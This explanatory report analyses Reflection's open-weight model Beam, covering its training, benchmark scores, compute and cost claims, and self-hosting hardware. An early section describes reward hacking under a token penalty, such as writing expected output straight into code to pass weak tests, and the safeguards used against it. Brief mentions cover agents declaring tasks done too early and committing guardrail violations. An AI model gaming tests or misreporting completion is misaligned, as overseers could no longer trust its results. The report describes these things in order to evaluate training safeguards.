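Coding agents learn by running programs, and a bad command could damage the machine or interfere with another attempt. Reflection gave each attempt its own sandbox, an isolated environment with the files and software for the task, and deleted it afterward. Marshall reports that the company ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments. At the peak, they used 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters, which Reflection rented from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

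This is about 13 sandboxes for each of the 100 million rollouts, and some of the extra sandboxes must have been used to check the tasks. For example, Reflection accepted a command-line task only if the reference solution earned full reward in all five of its runs and a script that did nothing earned no reward in any of its five.

A token penalty makes such checks more important because it makes cheating pay better. A model that writes the expected output straight into a program can pass a weak test with far fewer tokens than it would need to fix the bug. Reflection took several precautions:

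- It graded code in a separate sandbox, so the model couldn't tamper with the tests.
- It removed later versions of the code from the files, since they could contain the answer.
- It had another AI agent try to cheat on each command-line task, and dropped the tasks on which that agent succeeded.
- It had a judge model review solutions that passed the tests, and updated the judge's instructions as the model found new tricks.

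These precautions reduce cheating but can't rule it out. A judge can only recognize tricks that its instructions describe or that it can work out itself, and Reflection was still discovering new ones during the run.

Beam did much of its practice on a command line, which is also what it uses in Reflection's own harness, Mirror CLI. Many companies will use Beam in other harnesses, and a model can waste tokens on tools that are presented in an unfamiliar way. Reflection partly prepared for this by varying how it presented tools in Beam's training for general tool use. These tasks offered an average of 62 tools each, and the model either saw every tool listed in full or had to look up the ones it needed, with equal probability.

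### Mismatches and restarts

Reflection used one program to generate attempts and another to train the model on them. Both programs run the same model, but they do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they can calculate different probabilities for the same token. Training relies on those probabilities, so when they are off, the model is adjusted incorrectly, and the errors can build up until the run becomes unstable. Engineers call this problem training-inference mismatch, and Deutscher reported that Reflection's work on reliability concentrated on it.

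Rounding differences between the generation and training programs cause more trouble in a mixture-of-experts model. When two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes the rest of the calculation. Reflection recorded the experts that each token used during generation and used the same ones in training. It also recorded which tokens were candidates at each step, and ran the most sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision in both programs.

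The remaining disagreement between the two programs was small. It was about 40% of its usual level right after a restart, when both had identical weights, so most of the usual disagreement probably came from attempts written under older versions of the model.

Deutscher also described a system that automatically repaired certain data errors by resuming the run from an earlier point. The company said such measures let it train Beam with practically zero cluster downtime. Reflection's later figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. Pretraining had to recover from interruptions 103 times, about once every five hours. The median recovery took almost ten minutes to reach the first new step, then more than half an hour to get close to full speed.

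In the pretraining run, 77% of the time went into steps that counted toward the final model. The remainder includes 1.7 days when the cluster was deliberately used for other work. Reflection fixed many of the problems during the run, and the share rose to 92% in the last fifth. During reinforcement learning, the system recovered automatically from 89 of 99 recorded failures.

The interruptions wasted expensive chip time but should have had little effect on the model. Each pretraining restart resumed from a saved copy of the model and read the data in the same order as before. In reinforcement learning, Reflection saved a copy every two steps, so a crash of the training program erased at most two steps of learning.

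### Browsing without browsing practice

Reflection included no web search or browsing tasks in the first 83% of the reinforcement learning run. Yet the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, rose from 50.1 at the 27% mark to 57.9 at the 83% mark. For about half of that time, the model trained only on math, science and programming contests, and then only on software engineering. Reflection takes the gain as evidence that skills carried over from one field to another.

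Something clearly carried over to web search, perhaps persistence or the habit of breaking a question into parts, but this does not show that Beam taught itself to browse. The imitation stage included examples from every training domain, including web search, so the model had probably seen searches before the run began. It already scored 50 at the first measurement, so the gain of about eight points was in a skill it already had. Reflection also added search tasks for the last part of the run.

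### Merging the two experts

The Beam that people download is a third model, separate from the one that went through the four-week run. Reflection trained it to combine the two experts, starting again from the midtrained version. This student model first learned to imitate examples from both experts. It then generated its own attempts and learned to match one of the experts' probabilities for every possible next token.

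This stage used no rewards, so there was no token penalty. Beam learned to be brief on coding tasks by copying the agentic expert. With the same settings, Beam solved 40.2% of the DeepSWE tasks and the expert solved 43.4%, but Beam did slightly better on several other coding tests.

Reflection assigned the teachers by subject. The agentic expert taught code, math and search, the conversational expert taught ordinary conversation, and both taught instruction following. Savings on coding tasks may therefore not carry over to customer service chat, so a company that wants Beam for that purpose should measure token use on its own conversations.

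## How well Beam performs and what a task costs

By Reflection's own scores, Beam is about level with GLM-5.2 on coding and well behind the strongest Chinese open models, so the company promotes it mainly on cost. But when Reflection released the weights, it had published only an estimate of how much computation Beam's answers take, not a price.

### Reflection's coding scores

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job, such as compiling an old program or repairing a broken server, then runs a script to check the result. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code from before the fix and passes if the project's tests succeed after its changes. SWE-bench Pro works the same way but requires longer changes to larger codebases. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so a model is unlikely to have read the solutions online. Reflection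 also used DeepSWE to follow Beam's progress during training.

| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | Other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | Kimi K3 88.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 44.4 | 44.0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 65.5 | 62.1 | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | | Inkling 77.6 |

Terminal-Bench 2 has about 90 tasks, so GLM-5.2's 0.9-point lead amounts to less than one task and is not meaningful. The leads of Kimi K3 (about seven tasks) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (about nine) are harder to dismiss.

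The DeepSWE result is worse for Beam. A model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for efficient models, scores almost 30 points higher. Antonoglou puts that model in the same mid-sized class as Beam, so Reflection can't attribute the gap to model size.

Beam's best comparison is on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved about 16 more of the 500 tasks than Inkling. Inkling comes from Thinking Machines Lab, another American startup, so the score supports Reflection's claim to have advanced Western open models. However, the benchmark's bug reports and fixes have been public for years, and either model may have been trained on some of them.

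Small differences in the table also deserve little weight because different people ran the tests. Reflection tested Beam itself and took its rivals' scores from two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and DataCurve, as Pogorelec noted in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). An agent's score can change by several points with the harness, time limit or effort setting. For example, Reflection announced a DeepSWE score of 44.4 for Beam in October, but its November technical report gives 40.2 in a comparison with the agentic expert. The lower score would put Beam slightly behind GLM-5.2 instead of slightly ahead.

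GLM-5.2 was also easier to match than its successor, GLM-5.3, which was already out when Reflection announced Beam. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, published results from its own coding test for agents. GLM-5.3 scored 79% (roughly 50 of 63 points), GLM-5.2 scored 67% (roughly 42), and Kimi K3 scored 90%. A company choosing a model in October would have wanted a comparison between Beam and GLM-5.3, and Beam's rough tie with GLM-5.2 suggests that it would have lost.

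### Outside tests

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and the companies that host them, received access to Beam before the release. On October 5 it wrote that, by early signs, few open models it had seen used tokens as efficiently as Beam "for its level of intelligence" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict*, 2026). Because the comparison is relative to intelligence, a model can do well on it and still be a poor choice for work that needs a more intelligent model.

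Antonoglou cited the post when he told Marshall that Beam compares favorably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The post doesn't support that comparison, because it includes no token counts and no rivals' names. Reflection also left DeepSeek out of its chart of scores against tokens.

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Beam scored 30 on the day its weights came out, which put it tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. Reflection's terminal score can't be checked against this index because Reflection reported its result on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records that Artificial Analysis moved the index to Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, a month before Beam's release.

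The same update added AutomationBench-AA, the firm's version of a test in which agents complete office workflows by calling tools. Beam apparently scored higher here than in Reflection's own testing. The news aggregator Digg gave Artificial Analysis's figure as 48.5%, while Reflection had reported 39.3%.

A nine-point gap is too large to be luck on most tests of this kind, and the most likely explanation is that the two companies ran slightly different tests. They may have used different tasks, harnesses, effort settings or limits on the number of turns (rounds in which the model calls tools and reads the results), or scored the results differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) counts guardrail violations, in which an agent does something the task forbids, and even Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.55 of them per task in July. A grader that fails every such attempt will produce much lower scores than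 one that only records the violation. Reflection might also have tested an earlier version of Beam.

If the 48.5% is right, it is one of Beam's better results. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash placed third among all models, open and closed, with 42.6%, although competing models had improved by October.

Beam did poorly on a harder test of office work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, in which agents do the work of a tax professional. Beam passed 1.2% of the time at its highest effort setting. GLM-5.3 scored 4.4%, Kimi K3 4%, and Mistral Large 4 3.6%, while Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each scored 0.4%. All the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 graded attempts per model. Beam would then have passed three and Inkling one, which is too few to rank them against each other. None of these models can do the job unsupervised, which matters more to an accounting firm than how they rank.

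### Three to four times less compute

Reflection says that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less inference compute. It did not measure this on running hardware. It used a formula:

compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens

The formula includes a 2 because each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Since the formula is a product, the claimed saving can be split into one factor from Beam's size and another from its shorter outputs.

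GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so GLM-5.2 uses 1.71 times as much computation per token. The rest of the difference in computation per task must come from Beam's shorter answers.

| Claimed saving | Part from fewer active parameters | Part from fewer tokens | Beam's tokens as a share of GLM-5.2's |
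|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.71 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 4 times | 1.71 | 2.34 | 43% |

Beam therefore writes about half as many tokens as GLM-5.2 on these tests. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than a buyer might expect from the headline figure. The token penalty accounts only for this halving. The rest of the headline reduction comes from the network's design and would remain even if Beam wrote as many tokens as GLM-5.2.

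A customer who pays a host by the token saves money right away from shorter answers, but saves from the smaller network only if the host passes the saving on. A company that runs Beam on its own machines can benefit from both.

The ratio also depends on which settings Reflection chose for the comparison, because GLM-5.2 has two reasoning levels and Beam has an adjustable effort level. A fair test would plot each model's score against the tokens it uses at every setting, to show which model reaches a given score with fewer tokens.

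Reflection's chart plots scores against tokens for a selective group of models. It includes GLM-5.2, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's small open model, Muse Glimmer. It omits Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Muse Spark Open is also missing, but Meta released it ten days after Reflection published the chart. DeepSeek's absence matters most because its model is most likely to be both better than Beam and cheap to run.

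### What the formula leaves out

Reflection called the result an approximate comparison and not a measure of cost. Pogorelec writes that it omits prompt processing, the computation for attention, and the overhead of serving the model.

Leaving the prompt out of the formula makes little difference for a math problem, where the question takes up a few lines and the model writes thousands of tokens, but it matters a lot for an agent, which reads far more than it writes. Suppose a coding task requires reading 200,000 tokens of files and error messages, and GLM-5.2 writes 40,000 tokens while Beam writes 20,000. Based only on the tokens written, GLM-5.2 does 3.4 times as much computation as Beam. Including the tokens read lowers the ratio to about 1.9.

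The more the two models read, the closer that ratio gets to 1.71, the difference in active parameters. Beam could do better than this if it also opened fewer files or ran fewer commands, but the published figure doesn't show whether it does. (A chip processes a token of prompt more cheaply than a token of output, because it can handle many prompt tokens at once. The ratio of actual costs would therefore fall somewhere between 1.9 and 3.4 in this example.)

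Attention is harder to compare. Beam saves computation because most of its layers attend only to the latest tokens. GLM-5.2 uses a component called an indexer to select which earlier tokens to attend to. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives the limit as 2,048 tokens. The indexer searches the whole text, but it runs in only one of every four layers, and the next three reuse its selection. Z.ai says this sharing cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of a million tokens.

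With short texts, attention is a small part of the computation for both models, so the formula is close enough. With several hundred thousand tokens, both models do a lot of computation that the formula leaves out, and Beam's advantage could grow or shrink. Companies that plan to give Beam whole code repositories should measure this themselves.

Serving overhead includes the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. It also includes discarded work, such as the computation used for a drafter model's wrong guesses, which a count of generated tokens leaves out. Both Beam and GLM-5.2 can use a drafter model.

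Beam can also pass work to other systems. When Reflection gave it web access, it looked for other language models to query and used text-recognition services to read documents. Such services do their own computing, and some charge for it, but the formula counts only Beam's tokens. This omission shouldn't affect the reasoning tests behind the headline claim unless Beam had web access during them, but it could matter a good deal to a company that lets Beam browse freely.

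### From token prices to the price of a task

Hosts usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes:

cost of a task = input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written

A model at $2 per million tokens is cheaper than one at $1 if it needs a third as many tokens for the same task, but buyers tend to compare only the prices. Marshall reports that 23% of respondents to VentureBeat's September infrastructure survey considered the price per million tokens, about twice the share in August.

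Four providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, offered Meta's Muse Spark Open from its first day at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta did not say how many tokens the model needs for a task. On October 16, Reflection gave a token comparison for Beam but no price. Neither company had given buyers enough information to calculate the cost of a task.

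An example can still show how much money Beam's shorter output might save. It assumes that a host charges the same for Beam as for Muse Spark Open, and that Beam writes half as much as Muse Spark Open, as it seems to do compared with GLM-5.2. The task is a bug fix that takes Muse Spark Open 20 turns, starting from a 10,000-token prompt. In each turn, the model writes 1,500 tokens and gets back 3,500 from its tools.

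A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness resends the entire record each time, and the host charges for it again. Over 20 turns, this adds up to 1.15 million input tokens, compared with 30,000 output tokens. Many hosts discount text they have just processed, so the last column assumes 90% off for repeated input.

| Model and way of working | Cost at full input price | Cost with 90% off repeated input |
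|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open, 20 turns | $1.57 | $0.39 |
| Beam, 20 turns, half as much writing in each | $1.32 | $0.29 |
| Beam, 10 turns, as much writing in each | $0.47 | $0.17 |

Beam generates 15,000 tokens in both of its rows, yet one row costs nearly three times as much as the other at full price. Generated tokens make up only 8% of Muse Spark Open's bill in this example, so writing less in each turn saves little, while finishing in fewer turns saves a lot because the model rereads the record fewer times and the record stays shorter. Reflection's chart shows the number of generated tokens, which doesn't indicate whether a model wrote less per turn or took fewer turns.

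How much a host can charge for Beam while keeping it cheaper than Meta's Muse Spark Open depends on whether Beam only writes more briefly or takes fewer turns. At full input price, if Beam only writes more briefly, a task costs more on Beam once the host charges over 18% more per token than for Muse Spark Open. If Beam halves the number of turns, the host could charge three times as much per token and the task would still cost less.

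Strong models do differ this much in how they work. In Artificial Analysis's July results for AutomationBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 49 tool calls over 25 turns per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 calls over 14 turns. Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns, 13, but scored lower, and Artificial Analysis thought it was declaring tasks complete too early. Reflection's token penalty could also encourage stopping too early, so a low token count is a good sign only if the score is also good.

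Equal token prices may be a little unfair to Beam, because Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters and needs about 1.8 times as much computation per token as Beam. If hosts passed the full saving on to customers, Beam's $1.32 in the table would fall to about $0.74. They might not, since they also pay for memory, idle chips and staff.

Muse Spark Open reasons at its highest effort unless the user changes the setting, and Hugging Face advises developers to lower it for easy tasks. Someone who compares the two models at their default settings might therefore credit Beam with savings they could have gotten by lowering the reasoning effort on Meta's model.

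### Failed attempts and weaker copies

The cost of a working fix includes the failed attempts a company pays for along the way. If the company can check the results and try again, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On tasks like those in DeepSWE, Beam would need 2.25 attempts per success on average and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need 1.35, so DeepSeek's model could cost 67% more per attempt and still cost the same per success.

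On tasks like Terminal-Bench's, where the scores are closer, Kimi K3 could cost only 10% more per attempt than Beam before Beam became the better value. Beam therefore makes most sense for work it can nearly always do. For harder work, this calculation probably overstates Beam's value, because Beam will often fail again at a task it has failed once, and because an engineer has to spend time finding out that the fix is wrong.

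A cheap host may also serve a slightly worse model. Providers cut costs by quantizing the weights or limiting answer length, and they sometimes introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares hosted copies of open models with a copy the firm runs itself, using tests of tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts. In November, 24 of the 103 hosted copies scored measurably lower. The margin of error on the combined score averages more than four points, so smaller losses would often go unnoticed.

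The index covers Muse Spark Open and five other models but not Beam. A company that rents Beam has to check for itself how the host's copy compares with the published weights, for example by running the same hundred tasks on both.

### Beam's standing by December

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, a week after Beam's weights came out, and the ranking of open models changed again. According to FutureSearch's reading of the live leaderboard on November 26, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Intelligence Index with 46 to 47 points. Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, had 35, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 32 to 33.

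Beam scored 18 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. FutureSearch places it 11th of the 12 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis lists. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 on October 27 with heavily revised tests, so scores from before and after that date aren't comparable, and Beam's fall from 30 in October doesn't mean that the model got worse. Its drop from tenth place to 11th may not reflect a real change either, because the two ranks could come from different lists. Artificial Analysis keeps both a full leaderboard and a shorter selected list of open models.

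The index doesn't match Beam's purpose exactly. Coding, knowledge work, science and a general category each count for a quarter of the score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A company that wants a model to fix routine bugs doesn't need it to be good at physics. Some of the tests also give images to models that can accept them, and Beam handles only text.

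The choice of tests probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Beam and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek scores nearly twice as high on the index and is also far ahead on DeepSWE, which tests the kind of work Reflection built Beam to do. Beam's remaining possible advantage over DeepSeek is a lower cost per finished task, but Reflection has not published the token comparison that would settle this.

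Reflection said in its November 19 technical report that it is already training a larger open-weight model. FutureSearch gives Reflection a 5% chance of having the top open-weight model on the index at any point before 2028. FutureSearch says Reflection has the money and chips for a much stronger successor, but that its rivals will keep improving and that Nvidia might buy Reflection before it catches up.

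## Running Beam on a company's own servers

A company needs at least two of Nvidia's larger chips to run Beam comfortably, and people to look after them. Paying a host by the token is much less work.

### Why companies host their own models

One reason is data. A bank that sends prompts to a host has to trust that host with its customers' records, and a contract or a regulator may forbid it. Forlini reports that large companies are moving toward open models because they give more control over data security and costs. On the cost side, a company's own server costs the same each month however many tokens Beam writes, whereas an agent stuck in a loop overnight can run up a large bill with a host. (The server has a fixed capacity instead, so at busy times requests have to wait.)

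Companies also want to be able to modify the model and to avoid depending on a supplier that could raise the price or change the model's behavior without notice. Reflection AI promises enterprises on its website that they can avoid "vendor lock-in". Laskin went further in a remark that Constantin quotes: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." Laskin has a commercial interest in this argument, but it's true that customers of a closed model can't keep a copy of it.

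Self-hosting protects data only if the agent can't send it elsewhere. Beam used outside services when Reflection gave it web access, so a company that hosts Beam for privacy also has to restrict the agent's network access.

The Financial Times reported that open models' share of AI traffic at Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. In March, Turing Post objected that even committed advocates of open source didn't use open models in their daily work. The Vercel figures suggest this had changed by the summer, at least among web developers. They are weaker evidence of demand for self-hosting, because developers can use an open model through Vercel while another company runs it.

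Many of these models are Chinese. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The report found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). It recommended barring the models from federal contract work. If Congress agrees, contractors that want to run a model privately will need a non-Chinese one, which would help Beam even if it stays behind the Chinese models in quality.

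### Number formats and the size of the weights

Beam's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the size of each one. Three formats for storing parameters are common on Nvidia's chips.

BF16 uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. One bit holds the sign, eight set the number's rough size and seven hold its digits. The format can represent 128 values from 1 up to 2, which is precise enough for most training.

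FP8 stores each parameter in one byte. In the version most common for weights, four bits set the size and three hold the digits, so it can represent only eight values from 1 up to but not including 2. A parameter of 1.3 rounds to 1.25.

NVFP4, Nvidia's format, uses four bits per parameter, which allow only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. That would be far too crude alone, so each group of 16 parameters shares a scale, an FP8 number that multiplies all of them. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.03, the scale is about 0.005, and a parameter of 0.012 becomes 0.01. The shared scale adds half a bit per parameter, for a total of 4.5 bits. (A further scale for each large block of parameters takes almost no space.)

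| Format | Bytes per parameter | Beam's 501.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1,003 GB |
| FP8 | 1 | 501 GB |
| NVFP4 | 0.5625 | 282 GB |

Real NVFP4 files are larger than the calculated size because engineers usually leave the most sensitive parts of a model in a wider format. NVIDIA uses NVFP4 for most but not all of the layers of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. The calculated size is 309 GB, but the file is about 352 GB, according to Beam, a software company unrelated to Reflection and its model of the same name.

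Small models shrink even less. *Kimi-K3-DSpark — NVFP4 (weight-only, NVFP4A16)* lists one drafter at 6.6 GiB in BF16, 4.6 in FP8 and 3.71 in NVFP4 (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). These sizes are consistent with 2.6 GiB of the drafter staying in BF16 in all three versions. The drafter's publisher recommends the FP8 version for actual use.

Beam should come closer to the ideal because its experts hold about 493 billion of its parameters. If Reflection compressed all the experts and left everything else in BF16, the weights would take about 294 GB.

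### Why the idle parameters need memory too

The chips keep every expert in memory because the router chooses again for each token which 8 of a layer's 256 experts to use. If it picked at random, a layer would use about 96% of its experts within 100 tokens, or a short paragraph. With many users at once, nearly all the experts are in use nearly all the time.

A company could keep the experts in a server's main memory and copy them to the chip as the router picks them. Each token needs about 15.4 billion expert parameters, or 8.7 GB in NVFP4. A typical link between main memory and a chip carries about 64 GB a second, so copying alone would take 0.14 seconds per token and limit Beam to about seven tokens a second. A B300 chip reads the same data from its own memory in about a thousandth of a second. Keeping the most used experts on the chip would help, but Reflection balanced the routing during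 pretraining, so few experts are used much more than the others.

### Memory for long contexts

The chips also have to hold the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the attention layers need for earlier tokens. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. The size of the cache for one token is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × stored heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

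Here the 2 stands for a key, which the model uses to find a token, and a value, which it reads from that token. Only about nine of Beam's 52 layers, or one in six, need the whole text. If each layer stores eight heads of 128 numbers, as is common in large models, the cache for those nine layers takes about 37 kilobytes per token in BF16. A million-token conversation then needs 37 GB, compared with 213 GB if every layer kept the full text. The other 43 layers keep only the last 512 tokens and add less than 0.1 GB.

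Storing the cache in FP8 halves its size again. *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 + DFlash2 on 4× DGX Spark (TP4)* describes an FP8 cache for a smaller model on four of Nvidia's desktop machines. That cache holds 2.86 million tokens, enough for 43 conversations of 64,000 tokens each.

The table below gives the number of chips needed to run Beam with 20 agents, each with a record of 200,000 tokens. Under the same assumptions, the agents' FP8 cache takes 74 GB. Each chip has a tenth of its memory left free for the software's working data, and the number of chips is rounded up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 because engineers usually split a model into equal parts.

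| Format | H200 (141 GB) | B200 (180 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| FP8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| NVFP4, experts only | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Servers usually have eight chips, so one server of B300s could run two copies of Beam in FP8 or four in NVFP4. The H200, an older chip, can't calculate directly in four bits. It has to convert the weights to a wider format first, so NVFP4 saves memory on it but speeds up the arithmetic much less.

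### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally goes through all its active parameters to produce a single token. With few users, the chip spends most of that time fetching parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units are largely idle. Speculative decoding puts them to work:

1. A small drafter model proposes the next few tokens, for example seven.
2. Beam processes all seven in one pass and works out what it would have written at each position.
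3. The serving engine keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one that Beam rejects.
4. It replaces that one with a token of Beam's own. If Beam accepts all seven, the same pass supplies an eighth.
5. The drafter continues from the new end of the text.

Beam checks whether the draft matches what it would have written itself, though Deutscher describes this as checking for errors. It will therefore accept a mistake that it would have made, and it will reject even a correct answer if it would have given a different one. If Beam always picks its most likely token, the final text is the same as it would be without a drafter, as *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains.

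With random sampling, the engine compares the probability p that Beam gives a token with the probability q that the drafter gave it. It accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which Beam gives a higher probability than the drafter did. Together, these steps reproduce Beam's own probabilities exactly.

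Suppose Beam accepts each proposed token with probability α, independently of the others, and the drafter proposes k tokens. The chance that at least the first i survive is α^i. Adding these chances up, and counting the token that Beam always supplies itself, gives the expected yield of one pass:

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 7, this is (1 − 0.168) / 0.2, or 4.16 tokens.

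| Chance of acceptance | 3 proposed tokens | 7 proposed tokens | 15 proposed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.18 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 4.16 | 4.86 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 5.70 | 8.15 |

Longer drafts are worth it only if the drafter is very accurate. At 60% accuracy, the last eight proposals add almost nothing, but the drafter still has to generate them and Beam has to check them.

The gain in speed is smaller than the yield, because a pass with a draft takes longer than an ordinary one. *DynaDFlash* gives the time per token as the time to draft plus the time to check, divided by the yield. On a conventional model, where every token uses the same parameters, checking extra tokens adds no time until the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity. *The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) shows that this does not hold for a mixture of experts, where each extra token may need experts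 that the chip has not yet fetched. For Beam, eight tokens with random routing would use about 57 experts per layer, compared with 8 for a single token. Neighboring tokens often share experts, so the real number is probably lower.

### How DFlash 2 drafts, and what it gains

An ordinary drafter is a language model that writes one token at a time, so longer drafts take longer. *DFlash* instead uses a technique called block diffusion to predict a whole block of tokens in one step, with the large model's internal results as context.

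When a drafter guesses all positions at once, the guesses may not fit together. If a line of code could be "return None" or "raise ValueError", the drafter might combine them into "return ValueError". *H-Spec* (2026) explains that DFlash 2, from the startup Inco AI in August 2026, keeps 16 candidates for each position and uses a small selector to score neighboring pairs and pick a sequence that makes sense. DFlash 2 also mixes information from each position into the next, so the guesses don't get worse toward the end of the block. The drafter still needs its own key-value cache, which leaves less memory for conversations.

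Tests on GLM-5.3, another large mixture-of-experts model, give a rough idea of what Beam might gain from a drafter. Inco AI's *GLM-5.3-DFlash2* reports results on four GB300 chips, with the drafter proposing seven tokens per pass. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GLM-5.3 produced 5.48 tokens per pass and ran 3.2 times as fast as without a drafter, so each pass took about 1.7 times as long as an ordinary one. In general conversation, it produced 4.19 tokens per pass and ran 2.16 times as fast.

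The gain depends heavily on the model and on how busy the server is. Inco AI's results for two smaller models, in *GLM 5.3 Flash DFlash2* and *Qwen3.8 27B DFlash2*, also show this.

| Model | Requests at once | Speedup with DFlash 2 across five tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 2.16 to 3.39 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1.64 to 2.56 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 1.86 to 2.84 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 1.44 to 2.01 times |
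| Qwen3.8-27B | 32 | 1.01 to 1.45 times |

Qwen3.8-27B uses all its parameters for every token, so 32 requests keep the arithmetic units busy and leave little capacity for checking drafts. Two other drafting methods slowed the model down on most tests. *DScale* (2026) profiled the first DFlash on a small model and found that checking took 83% of the chip's computing time and drafting only 11%, so a faster drafter alone would hardly have helped. For one Nemotron model, vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16* recommends turning speculative decoding off to maximize total output.

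The speedup for agents will probably be smaller than these tests suggest, because agents spend much of their time reading and a drafter speeds up only writing. Tencent advertised a speedup of up to 4.2 times for its long-context drafter. *DFly2* (2026) shows that this figure covers only the writing phase on a single test. With reading included, the average speedup on agent tests was 1.22 to 1.67 times. A company planning to run coding agents on Beam should plan for a speedup in that range until it has measured its own.

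### From download to upkeep

**Download.** The standard edition takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the NVFP4 edition takes about 40 minutes. The company should check the files against their published checksums and keep its own copy, so it can reinstall the model even if Hugging Face is down or Reflection removes the files.

To run Beam on its own servers, a company needs a **serving engine**, a program that accepts requests from many users and runs the model on the chips. The two best-known open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. Both split a model across several chips, process many requests together and reuse the cache when an agent sends the same record again. They also accept requests in OpenAI's API format, so a company can often move an existing application to Beam by changing an address and a model name.

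Reflection's ready-made configurations save a good deal of work because small incompatibilities are common. In vLLM, for example, DFlash 2 does not run if the large model's output layer is quantized. Companies also need to tune for speed on their own systems, because vLLM (2026) found in tests on AMD chips that the effect of speculative decoding varied with the drafting method, draft length, model and type of work.

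Fine-tuning all of Beam's parameters takes far more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its latest correction, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and running averages of past corrections. That comes to about 8,000 GB, or the memory of 28 B300 chips, not counting the training text. Most companies will train an adapter instead. An adapter with 500 million parameters needs only 8 GB on top of the memory for Beam's weights, which stay unchanged.

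Fine-tuning can also make the drafter less useful, because it still predicts what the original Beam would write. If acceptance falls from 89% to 70% with seven proposed tokens, the yield drops from about 5.5 tokens to 3.1. The answers are still those of the fine-tuned model, but they arrive more slowly, and an engineer who checks only answer quality may miss the cause. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) is an open tool for training new drafters, including the DFlash kind. The cloud provider Nebius sells drafter training as a service, and its *Train the draft model for your workload* argues that a drafter works best when trained on text the customer's product actually produces. Nebius has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice follows directly from the formula.

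**Testing.** The company should run its own tasks on the standard edition, the quantized edition and the fine-tuned version, ideally before buying hardware. It can rent enough chips for a day to test the standard edition. A hundred tasks are too few to detect small drops in performance, because chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by about four points. The tests should also cover refusals.

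**Upkeep.** Someone has to install security updates, replace failed chips, watch for slow or strange answers and rerun the tests after each change to the engine. The model stays the same, which companies in regulated industries often want, but this also means Beam 1.0 will not improve. Open models overtake each other within weeks, so a company will probably want to replace Beam long before its server wears out. The same chips can run the successor if it fits in memory, but the company would have to train a new adapter and drafter because both are specific to Beam.

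### Owned hardware against a hosted service

A server costs about the same whether Beam is busy or idle, while a host charges only for use. The comparison below uses round figures for hardware and staff:

- A server with eight B300 chips costs $500,000 and lasts four years, or $125,000 a year.
- Electricity, cooling and space cost $50,000 a year.
- One engineer to run it costs $250,000 a year.
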